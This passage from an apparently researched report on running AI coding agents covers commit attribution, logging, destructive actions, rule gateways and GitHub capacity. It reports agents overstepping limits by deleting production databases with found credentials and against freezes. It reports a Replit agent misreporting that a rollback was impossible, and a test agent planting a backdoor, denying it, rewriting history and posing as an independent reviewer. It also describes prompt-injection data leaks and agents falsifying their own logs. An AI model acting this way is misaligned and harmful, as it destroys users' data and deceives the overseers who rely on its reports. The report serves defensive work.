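A signature is harder to fake. The signer uses a private key to sign the commit, and the code host checks the signature against the public key for that account. Copilot's cloud agent has signed all its commits since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), and GitHub labels them "Verified". Before this change, the agent couldn't work in repositories that require signatures. The label shows that the commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the code is safe or whose instructions the agent was following. A local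 agent that can use a developer's signing key produces commits with the same label under the developer's name.

Copilot's cloud agent also lists itself as the commit's author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a further line with a permanent link to the logs of the session that produced the commit. This is the most useful commit record for an investigator because it leads back to the prompts and tool calls. The link only helps while the logs exist, however, and GitHub lets users delete sessions.

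Build attestations cover the next step, from source code to finished software. An attestation is a signed statement that a particular file, identified by a cryptographic hash, came from a particular commit through a particular build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for attestations. At its first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build platform signs it. At the third, the platform also keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so an agent working inside the build can't forge an attestation.

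However, an attestation can accurately describe a malicious file. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, describes how attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, in December 2024. They got four releases containing cryptocurrency mining software into the main Python package registry. They uploaded two with a publishing token, and a missing attestation could have exposed those. The project's own release workflow built the other two from a cache the attackers had poisoned, so an attestation would have correctly described them as official builds. An ordinary build attestation also doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote the source code.

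OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for monitoring software, comes closest to covering the investigator's whole list. It records a task as a "trace" made of nested steps, each with a start time, an end time and labels. One step can represent the agent's run, with its model calls and tool calls nested inside. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names for the labels, which can include the agent's name, the model that produced the response and the tool called.

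Copilot can export such traces, but every category of identity and content is off by default, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*. A company can turn on identity alone, which adds the user's Copilot account, the local operating-system account and the machine's name. It can add prompts, responses or tool content separately if an investigation requires them. In VS Code, these separate choices work only in the newer type of agent session, and the older type has a single all-or-nothing setting.

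These traces come from the harness, not the model. But the harness usually runs on the same machine the agent works on, so an agent without a sandbox might be able to change the export settings or send false entries to the collector.

| Record | Who writes it | Could a hijacked agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author and co-author lines | Whoever makes the commit | Yes, easily |
| Commit signature | Whoever can use the key | Only if it can use the key |
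| Service's audit log | The service | No, but it can act under somebody else's credential |
| Build attestation | The build platform | Not at SLSA level 3, though it could corrupt the build's inputs |
| OpenTelemetry trace | The harness | Possibly, if it can reach the harness or the collector |
| Local transcript | The harness | Yes, without a sandbox |

Author lines and unprotected transcripts don't count as action provenance, because the agent can alter them. They are still worth keeping, because most agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, and an accurate author line saves a lot of time.

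GitHub's attribution for its own cloud agent reaches step 5 on the readiness scale because the signatures, co-author lines and log links come with every commit. The streamed prompts are at step 3. A company that runs another vendor's agent on its developers' laptops is mostly at step 2 and has to connect the records itself.

### GitHub's Actions Data Stream

Pipelines can be harder to investigate than laptops because the runner usually disappears when the job ends. In its 2026 security roadmap, GitHub acknowledges that after an incident, organizations often have "limited insight into what executed" and where data went. It plans to address this with the Actions Data Stream, which will send records of pipeline activity to a customer's own AWS or Azure storage in near real time.

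The stream will cover workflows and jobs across all of an organization's repositories, along with the third-party actions they use. GitHub will deliver events in batches and guarantees that each one arrives at least once, so some may arrive twice and customers have to remove the duplicates. Storing the events outside GitHub's runners is a sound design, because a process with root access on the runner can't delete them.

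The first version will omit network activity and security policy decisions, both of which GitHub marks as "future". Records of individual processes and files are a more distant goal. For the leaked code, the stream would show that the agent's job ran, when it ran, and which actions it used, but not the command that read the private repository or the server that received the data. A company could use the stream to find every job that ran a compromised action. This would be valuable after an attack like the one on tj-actions, but much less so after a prompt injection.

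The roadmap's targets were a public preview by late September 2026 and general availability by late December. No preview appears to have arrived by early December, so the stream looks at least two months late.

### Logs at each boundary in Agentic Workflows

Agentic Workflows records more, because its design already forces the agent's traffic through separate components. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes what the firewall, the API proxy, the MCP gateway and the agent's own container each log. The safe-outputs file adds a record of every write the agent requested. The GitLost attack, in which the agent copied a private file into a public comment, would probably have left these traces:

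| Boundary | What it records | Likely trace of GitLost |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Network destinations | Nothing unusual |
| API proxy | Metadata about model requests and responses | An ordinary series of calls |
| MCP gateway | Tool calls | The read of the private file |
| Agent's container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables | Probably nothing |
| Safe outputs | Requested writes | The comment containing the file's text |

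An investigator would need to compare the gateway's log with the safe-outputs file, because the log shows a permitted read, the file shows a permitted comment, and neither looks wrong on its own. The container's log is the weakest of the five records because it is the only one that comes from inside the environment where the agent runs its commands.

Permissions can also change between an incident and its investigation. Tenki, which sells a code-review tool, notes that GitHub's run summaries preserve the agent's configuration from the time of the run, so an investigator can see which tools and firewall rules the agent had, even if somebody has tightened them since.

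### The Snowflake case

In August 2026, the cloud security company Wiz described a case in which attribution worked. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes a workflow in a public repository belonging to the data company Snowflake that copied new issues into Jira, the company's internal issue tracker. The workflow handled issue titles safely until 18 June, when a commit that listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as co-author replaced the safe code with direct shell interpolation. This was the same weakness that the attacker in the Radware campaign was looking for, and it let anyone who opened an issue run commands on the runner. A condition in the workflow seemed to restrict who could trigger it, but that condition was always true for new issues.

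Wiz's Red Agent, an autonomous tool for security research, found the flaw on 23 June under Snowflake's vulnerability disclosure programme. It used the flaw to obtain a Jira token with read access to Snowflake's engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Snowflake repaired the workflow and replaced the token the same day. It then searched its audit logs and matched every anomalous query to Wiz's IP addresses, so it concluded that nobody else had exploited the flaw.

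The Git history showed when the flaw was introduced, so Snowflake had to search only five days of logs. Snowflake then used the audit log to identify who had used the token. The account name can't have helped much, because the token belonged to an account called "qa" that the workflow also used. Snowflake had to rely on IP addresses, which works well when the token's user is a researcher who will confirm which addresses are theirs. If a criminal had used the token through rented servers, the company would have known that somebody had read its projects, but not who.

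The co-author line is also weak evidence of where the flaw came from. It shows that Autofix contributed to the commit, but not which lines it wrote, what prompted the change or how carefully a person reviewed it. It is similarly unclear how much a person did in the attack. Wiz says that Red Agent worked "without human intervention", but its account of the exploit begins with "We crafted an issue title". Snowflake's logs can't show this, since the requests came from Wiz either way.

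### The Mythos 5 repository test

Attribution is much harder when an agent conceals what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026) covers the security test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

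In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project that it had wrongly connected with the test, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the branch's history with a cleaned-up version. It also used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The project's maintainer rejected the change anyway.

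Git allows this kind of rewriting, but it can be detected. Each commit's ID depends on its contents and on the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the ID of every later one. Anyone who has kept an old ID can tell that the history has changed. A branch is only a label pointing at the latest commit, and somebody with write access can move the label to a new chain of commits. GitHub shows a notice on a pull request's page when this happens. Many projects forbid such replacements on the main branch, but contributors often rewrite their own branches for innocent reasons, so the notice alone is weak evidence of tampering.

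Signatures wouldn't have exposed the second account either. The two accounts looked like two people on GitHub, and each could have registered its own key and produced properly signed commits.

The institute's own records connected the accounts. Willison (2026) reproduces the technical report's summary of the model's reasoning, in which the agent planned to time the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback". GitHub's records could not have contained this plan. The institute's staff also found that one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, which agents in later runs found and followed. Even a perfect log of each account's actions would therefore have combined the work of several agents.

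These records existed from the start, but nobody was watching them. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then searched the transcripts with automated tools and by hand. The institute now plans to monitor its tests as they run. It had deliberately switched off the models' safety filters, and it is still unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often agents will behave this way, but it is good evidence against relying on records that an agent can write.

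### The cost of complete records

Full transcripts are large because many harnesses resend the whole conversation to the model after every tool call. Suppose a task takes 200 calls and each adds 5 kilobytes of text. The first request contains 5 kilobytes, the second 10 and the last 1,000, so a log that stores every request in full needs about 100 megabytes, although only one megabyte of that is new text. If 25 developers each ran ten such tasks a day, the company would collect 25 gigabytes daily. Storing only the new text would cut this to a quarter of a gigabyte, but somebody would then have to reassemble each prompt to check what the model received.

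Vendors limit the volume of log data in ways that can remove evidence. GitHub trims each streamed record to one megabyte and flags the ones it has shortened, so requests late in a long session are the most likely to lose text. Interrupting the stream can also lose data. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, a stream that has been off for more than a week resumes from seven days back. The customer's copy would lack three days after a ten-day pause, and the whole period after a three-week pause.

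Private DevOps (2026) reports that GitHub now keeps pipeline records for less time too. Since 1 October, it has deleted the history of workflow runs according to the customer's retention setting, which is 90 days by default. It previously kept this history for more than 400 days whatever the setting. A company that once shortened the period to save on storage may not realise that it can no longer investigate older runs.

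Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A transcript contains whatever the developer typed and whatever the agent read, which could include customer records or a colleague's salary. By default, GitHub shows the Copilot cloud agent's sessions, including prompts and responses, to anyone with access to the repository, while sessions on a developer's own machine stay private unless the developer shares them. The open default helps reviewers understand a change, but it could reveal private material to colleagues if the agent read something they can't open themselves. Employees may also object to a permanent record of every question they ask, and some will switch to an agent their employer doesn't monitor.

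Logs can also leak credentials. Pipelines try to prevent this by masking, which replaces known secrets with asterisks. As Houwing recalls, GitHub's own security researchers warned in 2021 that masking offers little protection, because code in the workflow can read a secret and print it in another form. On 9 November, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a feature that scans the logs of finished runs for credentials. It is off by default, requires a paid security licence, and recognizes only the standard formats of known providers. It also sends no notifications during the preview, so somebody has to check the list of alerts, and a thief watching the logs may well find a credential first.

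Most companies would do best to keep two sets of records. The first would hold identities, model versions, tool names and destinations for a year or more, since these take little space and reveal relatively little. The second would hold the full text for perhaps 90 days, in an account that neither the agents nor their developers can change, and companies would open it only for an investigation. The full text still contains any hostile instructions the original agent read, so a model that investigators use to search it can end up following them too.

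## Preventing and reversing destructive actions

A log can show which agent deleted a database, but it can't restore the data. Narrow credentials don't fully prevent such a loss, because the agent may need the permission it misuses. Anyone who maintains a database has to be able to delete tables, for example. A command that is harmless on a test copy can be disastrous on the live database, and the server can't distinguish a planned cleanup from a mistake.

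Many services delete data as soon as a program requests it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how this worked at his employer Railway, which hosts applications and databases. Railway's programming interface (API) made whatever change an authenticated caller requested. APIs often omit the warnings and waiting periods that websites often put before a deletion, because a warning would only stall a script, and the engineer who wrote the script has supposedly thought about the consequences. When an agent makes the request, possibly nobody has thought about them. Abdelwahab adds that a person who makes a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse.

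### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's access to the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

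The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. He tried it anyway and reported, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work", though according to Fortune he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. A host should therefore show users their recovery options directly instead of relying on the agent to describe them.

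NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### The AWS interruption, December 2025

The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that a customer-facing AWS system was down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

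Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, according to The Decoder.

The two sides disagree mainly about blame. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but calls this a coincidence, since the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool or by hand. The role did make that possible, but an engineer working by hand would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment, so an overly broad role is more dangerous when an agent uses it. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and one outage is too little evidence to tell whether they are.

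According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, AWS also said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action. Amazon's statement doesn't specify whether somebody approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the founder's account of an incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before release. It ran into a credential mismatch, looked for another credential and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the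 volume turned out to hold the production database.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens and gave no warning. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

The backups seemed to have disappeared along with the data. Crane found a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

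On Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the two-day delay therefore seems to have been spent finding someone who knew a good copy existed and could restore it.

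When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" attracted a lot of attention. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules are more informative. Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's, so the agent had a written ban on destructive commands and ran one anyway.

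### Slower deletion and safer copies

Separate development and production databases would have protected Lemkin's data, provided the agent had no credentials for the production one. PocketOS had separate environments, but its agent could access a token that worked in both, so the separation gave little protection.

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete a resource until somebody turns the setting off. AWS and Google both offer it for their managed databases. It works well against a single careless request. But if the agent's credential can also change the setting, the agent may turn the protection off, treating the refusal as just another error to work around. A different account should therefore hold the permission to change the setting.

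Delayed deletion hides data immediately but keeps it for a while before erasing it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users of its website 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API erased volumes at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and also delayed the removal of backups. This costs little more than two days of storage, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon, a company that next checks its systems on Monday will have missed the Sunday afternoon deadline.

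A delay also doesn't help when the agent changes data instead of deleting it, for example by setting every price in a shop to zero. The shop then needs a backup or a log of changes that can return the database to an earlier moment. If it restores a backup, it loses the work done since that backup was made. With hourly backups that is at most an hour of work, whereas Crane's first restoration lost three months.

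Backups are much safer under credentials the agent can't obtain, such as those of a separate cloud account. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) warns that one well-meaning mistake can delete a database and its backups before anyone can react. Snowflake sells products for this problem, but the PocketOS incident came close to what it describes. Files on a laptop are often less protected than a cloud database, because a deletion from the command line usually bypasses the recycle bin. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files a few days after Lemkin's incident.

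A dry run lists what a command would change without making the changes. Railway's website similarly collects changes into a list that the user reviews before applying them. That review would have helped PocketOS if the list had clearly identified the volume as production, but the agent called an older part of the API that skipped it.

Prisma, which makes a widely used database library, added a safeguard to its command-line program in August 2025. The program detects when certain agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, try to reset a database, which would empty it. Prisma's guidance is that agents need a person's explicit confirmation to do this unless the database is a temporary one created for the task. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes Prisma 8, which has no reset command. Removing the command is a sturdier safeguard because it doesn't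 depend on recognizing the agent. An agent with the database password could still send a deletion command directly, however, so the password also needs limited permissions.

On the readiness scale, Railway's delayed deletion is now at step 5 because every customer gets it. Keeping backups out of an agent's reach is mostly at step 2 because customers have to set up the separate account and credentials themselves.

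### Checking rules before each call

A host can also refuse a destructive request before it reaches the database. AWS offers a service that checks agents' tool calls against rules written in the Cedar language. The service entered preview in December 2025 and became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a customer attaches a set of rules to the AgentCore gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it, whatever their order. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would never let the agent use.

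AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop's customer service agent. One rule permits refunds of less than $500, and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The rules would treat these requests as follows:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $300 on a 20-day-old order | Allowed | A rule permits it |
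| $300 on a 120-day-old order | Blocked | The age rule overrides the permission |
| $600 on a 20-day-old order | Blocked | No rule permits it |
| $300 on a 120-day-old order that the agent describes as 20 days old | Allowed | The gateway checks the date in the request |
| Five refunds of $400 on recent orders | Allowed | The gateway judges each call separately |

The false date gets through because, in AWS's example, the model writes the tool call, including the order date. A false date would work unless the refund tool looks up the order itself, whereas a false amount would gain an attacker nothing because the tool pays whatever amount the request states. AWS contrasts inputs the model writes with facts from the customer's signed identity token, such as membership level, which the model can't alter. Rules are more reliable when they depend on signed facts or on values that the tool acts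 on directly.

The five refunds need a rule that accounts for earlier calls. AWS's "temporal" policies are meant for this. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that they use Dogwood, a newer language built on Cedar.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between decisions, which makes it possible to translate its rules into mathematical formulas and search for mistakes. The analysis can find a rule that never applies, for example because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, or two rules that cancel each other out.

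The analysis is perhaps most useful for comparing an old rule with its replacement. In one of AWS's examples, a rule excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Somebody then adds a condition limiting the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter but allows more, because a customer ordering 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. A reviewer could easily miss this, but the analysis reports it automatically.

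Customers have to set up the rules themselves. According to Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway*, an agent can use any tool on a gateway that has no policy engine attached. The control is therefore at step 4.

### What Greenlight can and cannot prove

AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, is meant to help customers write these rules and check them more thoroughly. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. A language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions, then checks the rules for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before accepting a change, staff can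 see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both are outside the agent's harness, so the agent can't edit the rules.

The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that enforcing rules outside an agent is not new. He thinks Greenlight's main advance is that it checks every order in which an agent could call its tools, to find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

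Suppose a company has a rule that an agent may delete a database only after a backup check succeeds. Formal checking could show that no sequence of permitted calls deletes the database without a successful check first, but not that the backup works. Dickson notes that, according to AWS's documentation, the analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If the backup tool returns "success" after saving an empty file, the agent can delete the database without breaking the rule.

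*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS describes automated reasoning as proving or disproving statements with 100% certainty. That certainty applies to a precise statement about a model of the system, and the model can leave things out. For example, Dickson describes a rule that covers one spelling of a value but not another. Some questions also have no conclusive answer.

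The proof also covers only the gateways that the customer specifies. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found to contact Railway directly, so a rule on a gateway's deletion tool would not have applied. Greenlight might still have stopped the agent, because it blocks unapproved network destinations by default, but only if the agent had been running inside the sandbox and Railway's API was not on the approved list.

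Dickson emphasizes that a consistent set of rules can still be wrong. AWS's airline example shows how hard it is to write the right rules. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) reports that the airline makes 100,000 rebookings a day, and that mistakes in 1% of them could strand 1,000 people. Greenlight suggested a rule that no passenger may be left stranded, and proved that it holds. But somebody has to define "stranded", and a passenger with a confirmed seat three days later might dispute the definition. A gateway can stop the agent from cancelling a seat before it has found another, but passengers can still be stranded if every flight is full.

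Greenlight is at step 3. Its design is promising, especially for finding dangerous combinations like the one behind GitLost, but a few days of preview can't show how well it handles the vague policies most companies have.

### Asking a person

In *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that agents need firm rules because a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success. (The exact figure is nearly 37%.) The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. This is too pessimistic for most work, because an agent can often notice a failed test and fix its mistake, but it is more realistic for actions that the agent can't reverse.

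The traditional safeguard is to ask a person before each risky step. AWS argues that relying mainly on this sacrifices autonomy and can lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. It gives no figures for how often this happens. A high approval rate wouldn't prove fatigue, because most requests are legitimate and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. A better test would be to mix some harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many harmful ones the reviewer stops.

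Reviewer fatigue is still a serious problem. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would destroy something important. The reviewer sees a dangerous request about once in a five-day week, among 999 harmless ones. Spending ten seconds on each request takes about 33 minutes a day. If the agent had to ask only before irreversible actions, perhaps twice a day, the reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each request and still save time.

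It makes sense to have a person approve the few actions that nobody can undo, because a person may know things that no rule mentions, such as that the company needs an old database for a lawsuit. An agent working at night may have to wait until morning for approval, but the delay is usually worth accepting when the action is irreversible.

The agent also must not be able to give the approval itself. Crane wants destructive operations to require "confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this requirement, because an agent can type it too. A message to the owner's phone would meet it, and so would an email if the agent can't open the inbox.

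The service that will carry out an action, rather than the agent, should write the request for approval. PocketOS's agent apparently mistook the volume for a staging one, so it might have asked for approval to delete test data, and a careful person might have agreed. Railway could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to and how old its latest backup was, and included both in the request.

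Asking for approval doesn't help if the agent can act without waiting for the answer. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how the mode enforced this, after an agent had deleted files despite explicit instructions to stop.

### Actions that nobody can undo

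Restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't reverse what happened outside it in the meantime. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers still had to work without that data on Saturday morning.

| Action | What somebody can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | The data, if a copy survives | The interruption |
| Overwriting records | The earlier values | Good changes made since the backup, which somebody has to re-enter |
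| Publishing an access token | Security, by cancelling the token | Whatever a thief did first |
| Sending an email | Nothing, though a correction can follow | The recipient has read it |
| Publishing salaries | Nothing, though the page can come down | Copies and memories |
| Sending cryptocurrency | Usually nothing | The loss |

Hosts can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. A mail service could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a payment system could hold transfers until the end of the day. GitHub's Agentic Workflows similarly buffer writes. Delay achieves little unless a person or program checks the pending actions.

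Disclosure is harder to delay because an agent can leak data in an ordinary web request that looks like part of its research. Holding every request for ten minutes would make the agent useless. For confidential data, the host has to prevent leaks by limiting what the agent can read and where it can connect.

A sensible policy is to let agents act freely where somebody has tested that the action can be undone, and to require a person's approval where it can't be. Sorting actions this way is easy for a tool with one purpose, such as sending a payment. It is much harder for a shell, where one command might list files and the next might erase them. If a host can't classify a command, it should treat the command as irreversible, even though this will cause some unnecessary approval requests.

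## Capacity and cost under agent traffic

An agent can also cause trouble by making too many requests, even if each one is harmless on its own. A shared service may then slow down or fail for everyone, and the agent's owner may get a very large bill. GitHub is the best-documented case because it publishes its growth figures and monthly reports on its outages.

### How fast agent traffic has grown

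Agents opened roughly 4 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026. Claw Times (2026) attributes both figures, second-hand, to the technology publication The Information. The 4 million figure is harder to confirm, but GitHub's own data supports the March figure. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that began with an agent's draft in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, which implies about 18 million in March.

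An increase from 4 million to 17 million in six months is 4.25-fold growth, a doubling time of about 2.9 months (6 × ln 2 ÷ ln 4.25). At that rate, a quantity grows about 18-fold in a year.

GitHub's total load has grown much more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that commits grew about sixfold in a year and merged pull requests fourfold. Agents' pull requests started as a small share of the total, so even very fast growth initially added little. Their share rose from 17% in March to just over 40% in September, so total pull requests grew only about 2.5-fold while the agents' grew sixfold.

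| Measure | Period in 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests | March to September | About 6-fold | 2.3 months |
| All pull requests opened | March to September | About 2.5-fold | 4.5 months |
| Commits | April to August | 1.4 to 2.9 billion a month | 3.8 months |
| Merged pull requests | April to August | 90 to 130 million a month | 7.5 months |

The April figures in the last two rows come from Brightmoor (2026), and the August ones from GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

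GitHub also counts commits in more than one way. *Octoverse* (2025) reports nearly 1 billion for the whole of 2025. But GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion in September 2026 and called this more than five times the figure for September 2025, which implies well over a billion in September 2025 alone. Only figures from the same series can safely be compared.

### How one pull request loads many services

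When an agent opens a pull request, GitHub stores the new commits, checks whether they conflict with the main branch, applies the repository's rules, updates the search index and notifies people who follow the project. It also sends events that may start several workflows, and each workflow job usually takes up a runner and downloads the code again.

A count of pull requests can understate the load that agents add. Suppose a pull request triggers three workflows with four jobs each, so opening it takes 12 runners. If the tests fail and the agent pushes five corrections in the next hour, the total is 72. A person might have tested on a laptop first and pushed one correction, for a total of 24. A chart GitHub published in August shows completed Actions runs, apparently per day, rising from 15–30 million early in the year to about 115 million.

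Retries multiply the load further when requests fail. Most programs repeat a failed request, which works well for a brief fault. During an overload, the repeated requests add to the ordinary ones, so more requests fail and programs send more retries. The effect compounds across layers. If a browser calls a gateway, which calls a service, which calls a database, and each caller tries three times, one click can send 27 requests to the database.

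The usual remedies are to wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so that clients don't all retry at once, and set a retry budget, which might limit retries to 10% of normal traffic. These remedies cover retries by ordinary code, but an agent whose command fails may try a different command for the same purpose, which the software counts as a new request.

### GitHub's capacity plan

GitHub began work to increase its capacity tenfold in October 2025. By February 2026, it had decided to design for 30 times its scale at that time. Enggist reproduces the April post in which GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, explained these plans and named agentic development as the main driver.

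If commits kept doubling every 3.8 months, they would grow tenfold in about 13 months and thirtyfold in about 19, so the larger target is less extreme than it sounds. Nobody knows whether growth will continue at that pace, but a company that takes a year or more to build capacity has to plan for that possibility.

GitHub had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage by late October, according to Tom's Hardware. Fedorov wrote in August that GitHub had installed as much hardware in its existing data centres as the available power allowed. It has been moving the rest of its load to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which served 12% of the total in May and about 58% in August. Hüber reports in *GitHub* that the company expects to finish the move in 2027.

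Extra servers help most when the work divides easily among them, which it doesn't when many agents work on the same repository. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a redesign intended to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. Hüber reports that GitHub expects the redesign to raise total throughput by up to 35 times.

Some of the work so far is only a temporary fix. GitHub's August availability report (2026) describes moving a third of Actions jobs off a constrained cluster. Peak processor use on the cluster's cache fell from 98% to 80%, which GitHub estimated would give it three more months.

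### Which outages growth caused

It would be easy to blame all of GitHub's outages in 2026 on agents. GitHub's own reports don't support this.

| Date | What failed | Cause | Due to growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Merge queue | Faulty code | No |
| 23 April | Name lookups in one data centre | A new traffic-balancing mechanism | Indirectly |
| 27 April | Search | Mass scraping | No |
| 6 May | New review comments | A database counter reached its maximum | Indirectly |
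| 26 May | Actions | An automated review suspended GitHub's own service account | No |
| 6 August | Actions | Too little spare capacity during a routine deployment | Yes |
| 17 August | Most services | A new traffic peak | Yes |
| 20 August | Status of Copilot agent tasks | A database provider's outage | No |
| 26 August | Actions | A burst of events on a nearly full database | Yes |
| 5 October | Actions | A provider's network fault, then too little capacity elsewhere | Partly |

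The merge-queue fault was arguably the most serious for the users it affected, although it involved only 2,092 pull requests. A merge queue combines approved changes in order. For about three and a half hours, some merges silently reversed earlier changes on the main branch. Brightmoor notes that GitHub learned of this only from customers. Neither more servers nor an alarm for slow responses would have helped, because the service was responding quickly but producing wrong results.

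The search failure on 27 April probably came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. GitHub's April availability report (2026) describes anonymous scraping from over 600,000 IP addresses, designed to stay under GitHub's rate limits. The scraping made up 30% of the day's search traffic but arrived within four hours, and up to 65% of some types of search failed. The incident doesn't show how much load ordinary coding agents create.

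In the indirect cases, growth made preventable faults appear sooner. GitHub had introduced the traffic-balancing mechanism to support its growth, but it failed under a particular pattern of load. The database counter that ran out in May would eventually have done so anyway. GitHub's May availability report (2026) explains that engineers had enlarged the counter in the main table but missed a related one.

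The October outage had both kinds of cause. According to Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026), a partial network failure left requests waiting instead of failing immediately. They piled up until the service that assigns jobs ran out of memory. Its work moved to a healthy region, which didn't have enough capacity and began failing too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's runners didn't start within five minutes. Customers' own runners kept working, which is a modest reason to maintain some.

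### The outage of 17 August

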